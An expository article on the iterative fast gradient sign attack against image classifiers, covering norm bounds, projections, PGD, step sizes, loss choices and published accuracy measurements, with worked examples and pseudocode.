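# The iterative fast gradient sign attack, and how well norm bounds track what people see

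## Adversarial examples, norm bounds and the one-step attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would not. Researchers have studied these mostly in image recognition. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known case. A network correctly labelled a photograph as a panda. The researchers then shifted the pixel values by less than one per cent of their range, and the network labelled the altered image a gibbon with high confidence.

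*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method, a standard way to make adversarial images. The method repeats an older one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in small steps and keeps the result within a fixed distance of the original image, measured by a norm of the difference between the two. This limit is based on the assumption that an image within that distance still looks the same to people, or at least still shows the same thing. Whether that is true is an empirical question, which the wide use of norms does not settle.

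### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. When the input is a picture, it is represented as a list of numbers x, with one number per pixel for a grey picture and three (red, green and blue) for a colour one. A neural network passes this list through layers of arithmetic and produces one score per class. The constants in those layers, called the weights θ, come from training. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These serve as the model's probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest probability.

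The loss measures how wrong the model's output is on an input whose correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single image is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

Training uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker can use the same algorithm to compute the gradient with respect to the input, holding the weights fixed. This gradient, g, has one entry per pixel value, and g_i is the rate at which the loss changes as the i-th pixel value increases.

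Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were the first to report adversarial examples for deep networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, which required a way to measure the size of a change. For each image, they had to run a numerical optimiser repeatedly, adjusting the balance between keeping the change small and producing the chosen label.

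### Measuring the size of a change

Write δ for the perturbation, the altered image minus the original. The l_p norms are a family of measures of its size, with one formula for every p from 1 upwards:

‖δ‖_p = (|δ_1|^p + |δ_2|^p + … + |δ_n|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows the largest entry dominates, and l_∞ is simply the largest absolute change to any one value. The l_0 "norm" is a count of the values that have changed at all. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves the count as it was.)

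Suppose a picture has four grey pixels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and δ = (3, 0, −4, 0). Two values have changed, so l_0 is 2. The l_1 norm is 3 + 4 = 7, the l_2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the l_∞ norm is 4. For colour images, l_0 is slightly ambiguous. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs, while others count each value separately.

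These norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders, by wide margins. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changes a single value from 0 to 1 has a size of exactly 1 under all four norms. A second perturbation, which moves every value by 8/255, has an l_0 size of 3,072, an l_1 size of about 96, an l_2 size of about 1.7 and an l_∞ size of about 0.031. The first is therefore about thirty times larger than the second by l_∞, but about three thousand times smaller by l_0. The norms do not determine which of the two a person would notice first.

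After choosing a norm, the researcher sets a budget ε and allows only perturbations of size ε or less. The resulting inputs form the norm ball around x. For l_∞ this ball is a box, because each value may change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others.

The literature states budgets on two scales. Kurakin and colleagues keep pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 allows a shift of up to eight levels. Carlini and Wagner use a scale from 0 to 1, where the same budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper on defences that fail, uses the decimal form in its example of a testable claim, which is a stated accuracy under l_∞ distortion with ε = 0.031 against an attacker with full access to the model. Comparing budgets requires checking the scale, since ε = 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1 is about four times as large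 as ε = 16 on the scale from 0 to 255.

### The one-step attack

Suppose the attacker may move each of the n pixel values by at most ε and wants the loss to rise as far as possible. The loss of a deep network is a complicated function of x, and finding its exact maximum over the box is hard. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the function with its linear approximation at x:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

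Only the second term depends on δ. It is the sum g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_nδ_n, and the condition ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε limits each δ_i separately, so one can maximise the sum term by term. Where g_i is positive the best choice is δ_i = +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|g_i|. (Where g_i is zero the choice makes no difference.) The solution is therefore

δ = ε·sign(g), with a gain of ε(|g_1| + |g_2| + … + |g_n|) = ε‖g‖_1

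In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker computes the gradient of the loss once, keeps only the signs, and adds or subtracts ε at each pixel accordingly. Kurakin and colleagues say this takes one call to backpropagation. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label uses the loss for that label and reverses the sign to lower that loss.

Taking the sign of the gradient g solves the linear problem exactly under an l_∞ limit. Under an l_2 limit, the exact solution is a step along g itself, δ = ε·g/‖g‖_2, which puts most of the change into the pixels where the gradient is largest in magnitude.

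For example, let g = (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and ε = 0.03. Then δ = (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03), and the linear estimate of the gain is 0.03 × (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.12.

Tiny changes to individual pixel values can add up to a large change in a model's output when an image has thousands of values and every change raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a linear model. If its n weights have average magnitude m, the best perturbation raises the output by εmn, which grows in proportion to n even though ε stays fixed. Suppose that every entry of the gradient has magnitude 0.05, that the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and that ε is 8/255 of the pixel range, eight times the smallest difference an image file records. With four pixel values, the loss rises by about 0.006 and the probability falls to 0.894. With 3,072 values, and the same slope and budget for each,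 the loss rises by about 4.8, which would take the probability below 0.01.

Random noise of the same size does not have this effect, because its contributions to the loss mostly cancel out. In the example, choosing the sign of each change by coin flip would typically raise or lower the loss by about 0.09, roughly 1/55 of the change the attack produces. Kurakin and colleagues likewise report that networks misclassify adversarial images far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger.

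Goodfellow and colleagues thought the linear approximation was good enough to explain adversarial examples entirely, and argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. As evidence, they moved a handwritten digit along the FGSM direction and plotted the network's ten class scores. The scores were visibly piecewise linear in ε, and the wrong answer was stable over a wide range of ε. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, tested the linearity assumption directly by splitting the line from an image to its FGSM version into the segments on which the network is linear. It found many segments, more than along random directions. Taken strictly, this contradicts the assumption of local linearity. The two findings may be compatible, since a path of many short straight pieces can still be roughly straight, but the term "locally linear" needs to be used more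 carefully than it was in the original argument.

The dispute is about why FGSM works, not whether it does, but it suggests a weakness in the attack. If the slope changes along the way, the gradient at x is a worse guide further out. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that successful perturbations line up less with the original gradient as they grow. This makes it appealing to take short steps and recompute the gradient after each, as the basic iterative method does.

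### Access, transfer and adversarial training

Computing g requires the model's weights. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an attack as white-box if the attacker has complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters, and black-box if the attacker can only observe its outputs. Carlini and Wagner defend white-box access as a conservative assumption, because an attacker without it can train a substitute model, attack that, and try the results on the real target.

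The detour works because an adversarial image made to fool one model often fools another, even one with a different architecture or different training data. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, which makes them vulnerable to changes in the same directions. They made adversarial digits using a deep network and tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A third model, with a clearly non-linear design, agreed with the deep network in only 54.3% of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

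Adversarial training is the corresponding defence. During training, the defender generates adversarial examples against the current model and trains it to label them correctly. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, this cut the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' network on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues gave the idea its general form:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

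Here S is the set of allowed perturbations and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the worst allowed change to each image. The outer minimisation is the training, which searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. FGSM tries to solve the inner problem in one step. If the worst-case loss is small for an image, no attack can fool the model on that image with a perturbation in S. This guarantee does not cover perturbations outside S.

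### Three things a norm bound might guarantee

Mądry and colleagues say that S, the set of allowed perturbations, should capture perceptual similarity. They take the l_∞ ball as a natural version of it and leave fuller notions to later work. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes this use of norms as typical of both attacks and defences. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, a 2019 study, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used such norms in their attacks. A fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no distance metric is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity, and said they used the three common ones because earlier work had.

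Part of the problem is that "perceptually similar" can mean several different things. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attacks by what the attacker has to preserve, and their categories help distinguish these meanings.

A bound might guarantee that the change is invisible, so that a person comparing the altered image with the original cannot tell which is which. It might guarantee only that the change is label-preserving, meaning that people can see it but still give the image its original label. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate this kind of requirement with someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get past an automatic filter. The viewers will accept odd cropping as long as they can follow the fight. Or the bound might guarantee that the image arouses no suspicion, which depends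 only on whether a person would take the input for a real one. There need not be an original to compare it with. Their example is a recording that passes for an ordinary advertisement while issuing commands to a voice assistant.

Invisibility is the most demanding of these. If nobody can tell the altered image from an unremarkable original, people will presumably label the two alike and find neither suspicious. But an alteration can preserve the label or avoid suspicion without being invisible. A photograph of a cat under heavy grain still shows a cat, but it may well look tampered with. A 3 neatly redrawn as an 8 looks innocent, even though its label has changed. So evidence that people can still name what is in an image does not show that they miss the alteration.

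Researchers seem to choose perturbation budgets with different goals. An ε of 0.25 on handwritten digits lets every pixel change by a quarter of its range, which is hardly invisible, so the most one could expect is that the digit stays legible. For photographs, Kurakin and colleagues stopped at 16 out of 255 because, they said, people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a 2025 study of attacks on machines that read voting ballots, calls perturbations of up to 8/255 imperceptible on its images and those of 16/255 or more noticeable. Both statements look like impressions rather than measurements, and the images differ, so the two need not conflict. They do suggest that a change too small to notice in one kind of picture may be visible in another.

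A norm ball can also leave out images that look just like the original and include images that do not. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, a 2019 paper, therefore holds that closeness in an l_p norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Including images that look different weakens the claim in *RobustBench*, a 2020 benchmark for comparing defences, that robustness to small l_p perturbations is necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary only if every image in the ball deserves the original label. If people would label even one image in the ball differently, a model that returns the same answer throughout the ball is wrong about that image, and the benchmark will count the error as a success.

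## How the iterative attack builds an adversarial example

The basic iterative method (BIM), also called iterative FGSM (I-FGSM), takes a small FGSM step, clips the result back into the norm ball, and computes a new gradient at the clipped point before stepping again.

### The update and the clipping rule

Let x be the original image, with pixel values from 0 to 255, let y be its correct label, and let L be the loss with the model's weights held fixed. The attack starts at x_0 = x and repeats

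x_{t+1} = Clip( x_t + α·sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and ∇L(x_t, y) is the gradient with respect to the image, computed afresh at the current image x_t. The clipping treats each pixel value separately. If x_i is the original value and v_i is the value after the step, then

Clip(v_i) = min{ 255, x_i + ε, max{ 0, x_i − ε, v_i } }

The inner maximum raises v_i if it has fallen below 0 or below x_i − ε, and the outer minimum lowers it if it has risen above 255 or above x_i + ε. With ε = 16, a pixel value that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 84 to 116, one that starts at 250 from 234 to 255, and one that starts at 5 from 0 to 21. The limits are always relative to the original image, so repeated steps cannot move a pixel value more than ε from where it started.

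Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1 and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations, which is 1.25ε for ε up to 16 and ε + 4 for larger values. They chose this rule heuristically, to give the image enough steps to reach the edge of the ball while limiting computation. A pixel value needs ε steps in one direction to reach its limit. At ε = 16, the 20 iterations leave room for two steps in the wrong direction, since 18 steps one way and two the other give a net change of 16.

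If α and ε are whole numbers, the image at every step has whole-number pixel values, so an attacker can save it as an ordinary image file without rounding. Not all attacks have this property. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) point out that some perturbations that fool a model accepting 32-bit inputs are too small for an 8-bit image to record.

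In pseudocode, the whole attack is:

```
Input: image x, label y, budget ε, step size α, number of steps N
1. lo ← max(0, x − ε)           (for each pixel value)
2. hi ← min(255, x + ε)         (for each pixel value)
3. x' ← x
4. repeat N times:
5.     g ← gradient of L(x', y) with respect to x'
6.     x' ← x' + α·sign(g)
7.     x' ← min(hi, max(lo, x'))
8. return x'
```

With N = 1 and α = ε, the attack is the same as FGSM except for the clipping to the pixel range. Each iteration of lines 5 to 7 requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so twenty steps take about twenty times as much computation as FGSM.

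Line 7 is an exact projection. To project a point v onto a set means to replace it with the closest point in the set, that is, to find the allowed z that minimises

(z_1 − v_1)² + (z_2 − v_2)² + … + (z_n − v_n)²

Finding the closest allowed point to v is in general an optimisation problem. Here, the l_∞ ball only confines each z_i to an interval, and the pixel range only shortens that interval. No constraint links one pixel value to another, so we can minimise each term of the sum separately. The closest point to v_i is v_i itself if it lies inside the interval, and the nearer end if it does not. The clipping rule returns this point. Clipping to the ball and then to the pixel range gives the same result as the reverse, because the two intervals overlap.

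The iterative attack can also work on systems other than neural networks and inputs other than images. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers*, Sofer, Shaked and colleagues (2025) wrote the update in terms of the perturbation, as δ_t = clip(δ_{t−1} + α·sign(g)), with every entry held between −ε and ε. They applied it to numerical solvers that had not been trained on data, such as those that recover a signal from a few measurements, and found that these were vulnerable too. The attack requires only that the output can be differentiated with respect to the input, and that some small change to the input has a large effect.

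### A worked example with two pixels

Two pixel values are enough to show how the iteration can beat the single step. Suppose the loss, as a function of the perturbation, is

J(δ) = 2δ₁ − δ₂ + δ₁δ₂

and let ε = 3 and α = 1, with both pixel values far enough from 0 and 255 for the pixel range not to matter. The gradient is (2 + δ₂, δ₁ − 1). At the starting point (0, 0) it equals (2, −1), so FGSM raises the first value by 3 and lowers the second by 3. The linear approximation predicts that J will rise to 9. The actual value at (3, −3) is 6 + 3 − 9 = 0, so FGSM has spent its whole budget and gained nothing.

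BIM first moves the image in the same direction as the one-step fast gradient sign attack, but by a smaller amount. Where an entry of the gradient is zero, its sign counts as zero, so the step doesn't change that pixel value.

| Steps taken | δ | J(δ) | Gradient at δ | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (2, −1) | (+1, −1) |
| 1 | (1, −1) | 2 | (1, 0) | (+1, 0) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 3 | (1, 1) | (+1, +1) |
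| 3 | (3, 0) | 6 | (2, 2) | (+1, +1), clipped to (0, +1) |
| 4 | (3, 1) | 8 | (3, 2) | (+1, +1), clipped to (0, +1) |
| 5 | (3, 2) | 10 | (4, 2) | (+1, +1), clipped to (0, +1) |
| 6 | (3, 3) | 12 | (5, 2) | clipped to (0, 0) |

The iteration ends at (3, 3) with J = 12, the highest value in the box. (J is a straight line in either variable when the other stays fixed, so its maximum must lie at a corner, and the other three corners give 0, 6 and −18.)

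The slope of J in the second direction is δ₁ − 1, which is negative at the start and turns positive once the first pixel value has risen by more than 1. Whether to raise or lower the second pixel value therefore depends on how much the first has changed, which the gradient at the original image does not take into account. Without the product term, J would be 2δ₁ − δ₂, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and both attacks would finish at (3, −3) with J = 9. Recomputing the gradient helps only where the loss is curved or, in a network built from linear pieces, where the path crosses from one piece into another.

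In this example, stopping early leaves J well below its maximum. For ε = 3, the rule of Kurakin and colleagues gives 3.75 iterations, so three or four depending on the rounding. After three steps J is 6, half the maximum, and after four it is 8. Reaching the corner takes six steps because the second pixel value first moves the wrong way, then pauses, and then has farther to go.

### Choosing the label to attack

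The update above raises the loss for the correct label and leaves open which wrong label the model will choose. Kurakin and colleagues found this unsatisfying for ImageNet, a collection of photographs with so many classes that a successful attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. They therefore added a second version, the iterative least-likely-class method. The attacker first runs the model on the unaltered image and notes the class with the lowest probability, y_LL. The update then becomes

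x_{t+1} = Clip( x_t − α·sign(∇L(x_t, y_LL)) )

As in the targeted form of FGSM, the attacker uses the loss for the target label and reverses the sign, which raises the target's probability. The step size, number of iterations and clipping remain the same. Because the least likely class is usually very unlike the true one, a successful attack causes a gross mistake, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane. Wiyatno and colleagues compare the original version to undoing the model's training, and this version to training the model's output towards a false label, though both change only the image.

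With only two classes, the targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, since lowering the probability of one label raises that of the other. With more classes, they can take different paths. In theory, an attack on a chosen target should be harder than one that accepts any mistake. But *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that trying every wrong label in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted run, and advises testing both.

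A defender can use the same update. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) runs BIM on an image that a detector has already flagged as adversarial, raising the loss for the label the model currently gives it. That label is presumably wrong, so pushing the image away from it may bring back the right one. The defender does not have the original image, so the clipping keeps the result close to the flagged one.

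### Steps and projections for other norms

The scheme extends to other norms once the attacker has rules for the step and the projection. The step is the vector d of size at most α that maximizes the linear estimate g·d. Under l_∞ this is α·sign(g), and under l_2 it is α·g/‖g‖_2, as in the one-step attack. The l_2 case follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since g·d ≤ ‖g‖_2‖d‖_2 ≤ α‖g‖_2, with equality when d points along the gradient and has length α.

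Let G be the largest absolute value among the entries of g. Under l_1, g·d ≤ G(|d_1| + … + |d_n|) ≤ αG, with equality when the whole step goes to one pixel value whose gradient entry has magnitude G. The best step therefore changes only one pixel value.

For a gradient g = (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and step size α = 1, the l_∞ step is (1, −1, 1, −1), the l_2 step is about (0.85, −0.43, 0.21, −0.21), and the l_1 step is (1, 0, 0, 0).

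If a perturbation v is longer than ε, its l_2 projection onto the ball of radius ε is εv/‖v‖_2, which has the same direction as v and length ε. No point in the ball is closer to v, because the projection is ‖v‖_2 − ε away from v, and by the triangle inequality any z in the ball is at least ‖v‖_2 − ‖z‖_2 ≥ ‖v‖_2 − ε away.

The l_1 projection takes a little more work. One minimises ½Σ(z_i − v_i)² subject to Σ|z_i| ≤ ε. Adding a multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives z_i = v_i − λ where z_i is positive and z_i = v_i + λ where it is negative. Every entry therefore moves towards zero by the same amount λ, and entries smaller than λ become exactly zero:

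z_i = sign(v_i)·max(|v_i| − λ, 0)

If v already lies in the ball, λ is 0. Otherwise, λ is the value that makes the absolute values of the projection's entries add up to ε. For v = (5, 2, −1) and ε = 4, λ is 1.5 and the projection is (3.5, 0.5, 0). This operation, called soft thresholding, tends to leave few pixel values changed.

The pixel range causes a difficulty for l_1 attacks that the l_∞ attack does not have. Earlier l_1 attacks projected onto the ball and then clipped to the pixel range, which always gives a permitted image, but not necessarily the one closest to the point being projected. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) proved that the clipped image is never further from the original in l_1 distance than the exact projection, and is often nearer, so the attack misses part of the permitted set.

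Suppose, for example, that pixels run from 0 to 1, two pixels start at 0.8 and 0.5, ε = 0.6, and a step has produced the perturbation (1.0, 0.4). Soft thresholding alone gives (0.6, 0). The first pixel can rise by only 0.2, so clipping leaves (0.2, 0), with two thirds of the budget unused. The closest permitted perturbation is (0.2, 0.4), which uses all of it. Putting the clipping inside the formula finds this perturbation, because λ then accounts for the pixel limits. Croce and Hein showed that this takes about as long as the ordinary l_1 projection and that it improved nearly all the l_1 attacks they tried. In principle the same problem arises under l_2, where shortening and then clipping also falls short of an exact projection. It matters most under l_1 because the budgets there are so much larger. On small colour images, Croce and Hein used 12 for l_1, against a standard 0.5 for l_2 and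 8/255 for l_∞.

The pixel range also makes the one-pixel step impractical. No value can change by more than 1, so using up an l_1 budget of 12 means changing at least 12 values. Within that range, the steepest step pushes the pixel value with the largest gradient to its limit, then the next, until the budget runs out. Croce and Hein calculated that for an image with random pixel values and a realistic budget, this step changes more than 2ε values on average. With ε = 12, that is only a couple of dozen of the 3,072 values, too few for an attack limited to perhaps a hundred steps. Their own attack changes a fifth of all values in its first step and fewer as it goes.

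BIM clips after every step, and recent work on $\ell_1$ attacks shows how much this matters. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) added a second limit, a cap on the change to any single value, to three existing attacks. They enforced both limits and the pixel range together by exact projection inside the loop, then compared this with running the attacks uncapped and clipping the finished perturbation. Projection inside the loop preserved up to 88 percentage points more of the attacks' success, because an attack that is clipped along the way can use the next gradient to find other changes to make. On ordinarily trained models, it kept at least 95% of the original success rate with a cap of 32/255 or less in all 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset.

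### Random starts and the name PGD

BIM always starts at the original image. Mądry and colleagues used an attack that starts at a random point in the ball, and an attacker can rerun it from new random points and keep the best result. They called it projected gradient descent (PGD), the general name in optimisation for alternating gradient steps with projections. The attack increases the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss.

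A random start is useful partly because the gradient at the original image can be misleading. Training against FGSM can produce a model whose loss is oddly shaped close to each training image, so that the gradient there points in a useless direction even though the loss is much higher further away. This is a form of gradient masking. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an experiment by Tramèr and colleagues on such a model, in which a random nudge followed by one gradient step fooled the model more often than two steps of BIM. If the gradient at the original image had been informative, using part of the allowed perturbation for a random move should not have helped.

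The other reason is that a loss can have several peaks. In the two-pixel example, the corner (−3, −3) is also a local maximum, with J = 6. The gradient there is (−1, −4), so each step moves the point out of the box and clipping returns it to the corner. Any run that starts with δ₁ below 1 and δ₂ below −2 ends there, and such points make up a ninth of the box. A single random start can therefore do worse than starting at the original image. Restarts reduce this risk. At least 28% of random starting points lead to the true maximum at (3, 3), so ten independent runs would all miss it less than 4% of the time.

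PGD may work better on real networks than in that example. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and compared the final losses. The peaks it found were far apart, in directions nearly at right angles to one another, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist in places gradient methods rarely reach.

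BIM and PGD differ so little that writers often ignore the difference. Carlini and colleagues call the two nearly identical apart from the initial random step. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of attacks on network intrusion detectors, defines PGD as essentially multi-step BIM with a random start. Papernot and colleagues' report on the CleverHans software library describes Mądry and colleagues' method as the basic iterative method applied to random starting points, and the library's PGD attack has a setting that turns the random start on or off. Other papers use "PGD" even for runs that start at the original image.

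The loose naming does little harm as long as a paper states where its runs started and how many it used. Because the two attacks are so similar, reporting results for both adds little. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) warns that very similar attacks are unlikely to give very different results, and recommends pairing one of them with an attack that uses a substantially different strategy.

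### Step size, number of steps and choice of loss

Published settings for the attack vary considerably. The step size times the number of steps, αN, is the most any pixel value could change, and dividing it by ε makes the settings comparable. The next table includes *MemLoss* (2025), a paper on adversarial training whose test settings are typical of recent practice. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

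| Source and images | ε | α | Steps N | αN/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, handwritten digits | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, training | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, hardest test | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| *MemLoss*, CIFAR-10, five restarts | 8/255 | 0.01 | 40 | 12.75 |

An attack that starts from the original image can reach any edge of the ball in a straight line if the ratio of its total step length to ε is at least 1. From a random start, the opposite edge can be almost 2ε away, so a ratio below 2 can leave part of the ball out of reach. With 40 steps of 0.01, a pixel perturbation that starts at −0.3 can get no further than +0.1.

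With a large step, the attack crosses the ball quickly but may never settle. Suppose a random start puts the two-pixel example at (0.6, −1.5). With α = 1, the attack alternates forever between that point and (1.6, −2.5), with J below 2. With α = ½, the same start leads to (3, 3), where J = 12. Croce and Hein (2020) saw a milder form of this on real models in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. With a fixed step size, the loss soon levelled off, usually below the best value they could reach. Very small steps avoided the plateau but didn't give better results. They concluded that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. They instead start with a step of 2ε and halve it whenever too few recent steps have raised the loss, resuming each time from the best point so far.

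A larger step can make the attack stronger. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tuned the attack on its own model and found that a step of 0.01 did more damage than one of 0.007. The same paper checked for a wrong label at every step of every restart. This test is stricter than checking only the final image, because the loss can fall from one step to the next, and a run can reach an image that the model mislabels and then move away from it.

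To check whether an attack uses enough steps, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number and seeing if the attack succeeds more often. They expect attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with ε = 8/255 to level off within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1, but mention cases that took a million. An attack that passes this test can still miss many adversarial examples, because extra steps only refine the search around one local maximum of the loss, and finding others takes random restarts. The CIFAR-10 model in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) kept 57.4% accuracy under the standard attack and 57.2% when the number of steps rose to 100. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starts, and accuracy fell to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 test images. Chance alone would typically shift a result from a subset that size by about 1.6 points,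 so it probably does not explain the whole drop.

The loss matters because its gradient can vanish. Write z_i for the score the network gives class i before the softmax function, and p_i for the resulting probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i∇z_i

When the model is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, and the whole expression is close to zero. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so the l_∞ attack would still work in exact arithmetic. But a computer rounds a small enough entry to zero, and the attack then leaves that pixel value unchanged.

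A model can become that certain without being any harder to fool. Multiplying all its scores by ten changes none of its decisions but pushes the probabilities much closer to 0 and 1. Croce and Hein showed this effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every gradient entry of the released model was zero, and PGD achieved little against it. When they divided the scores by a constant, which changes no label, the same attack sharply reduced the measured robustness.

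Carlini and Wagner's loss avoids the softmax function by subtracting the correct class's score from the highest score among the wrong classes, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. It still depends on the scale of the scores, so extreme scaling could again cause trouble. Croce and Hein therefore divide this difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, which cancels the scale. On the l_∞ defences they tested, their loss was sometimes far better than Carlini and Wagner's and never much worse.

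### What a run of the attack does not guarantee

The attack may not change the predicted label. Kurakin and colleagues say this, and call every image it produces "adversarial" whether or not the model gets it wrong. The iteration raises the loss, which makes a mistake more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The model is right whenever it gives the correct label a probability above one half, which means a loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69. With K classes, it is wrong whenever that probability is below 1/K, which means a loss above log K, or about 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Between those limits, the model can be right or wrong. For example, if the correct class has probability 0.3 and no other class exceeds 0.2, the loss is 1.2 and the predicted label is still correct.

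The attack also doesn't always find the worst image in the ball. Carlini and colleagues note that computing the true worst case is usually intractable, and the two-pixel example shows how a search can stop at the lower of two peaks. Shirian and colleagues observed this in an adaptive l_1 version of PGD on a vision transformer, a type of image classifier. The attack succeeded on 63.5% of images under an l_1 budget alone, and on 67.25% after they added a cap of 4/255 on the change to each value. Every perturbation that respects the cap was also available without it, so the uncapped search must have missed some that worked. Because a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, the robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the real figure.

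The attack maximises the loss within a given budget rather than finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so it does not stop when the label changes. Suppose that in the two-pixel example the label changes once J exceeds 5. A perturbation of (1.8, 1.8) would be enough, but the attack continues to (3, 3). Attacks such as DeepFool, which Wiyatno and colleagues describe, estimate where the nearest decision boundary lies, move towards it and stop just beyond it. A user of BIM can approximate this by searching over ε separately for each image. Without such a search, people who look at the output will usually see a change that reaches the limit of the budget, even where a much smaller one would have fooled the model.

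## Measurements of the attack on image classifiers

Kurakin and colleagues first measured the attack on Inception v3, a Google classifier for ImageNet photographs. They altered all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with FGSM, the basic iterative method and the iterative least-likely-class method, at budgets from ε = 2 to ε = 128 out of 255. For each method and budget, they recorded top-1 accuracy, the share of images the model labels correctly, and top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct label is among the model's five most probable.

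### How accuracy falls with the budget

Even at ε = 2, FGSM cut top-1 accuracy by half and top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Accuracy then stayed nearly level up to ε = 32 and fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128. Kurakin and colleagues attribute the later fall to image damage, since FGSM changes every pixel value by ε. At large ε, even people cannot recognise the picture, so mistakes on such images hardly count as adversarial examples.

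The basic iterative method reduced accuracy more than FGSM when ε was below 48, but raising ε further did not make it more effective. The least-likely-class method made the model mislabel most images even at fairly small values of ε. Both methods use finer perturbations than FGSM, so images stayed recognisable at values of ε where FGSM ruined them.

Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at 16 or below in all later experiments. They had the impression that people see such changes as slight noise at most, and the attacks already fooled the model on many images within that limit. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained their own versions of Inception v3 in the ordinary way and give exact top-1 figures for them in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*.

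| Attack | Unaltered | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Basic iterative | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

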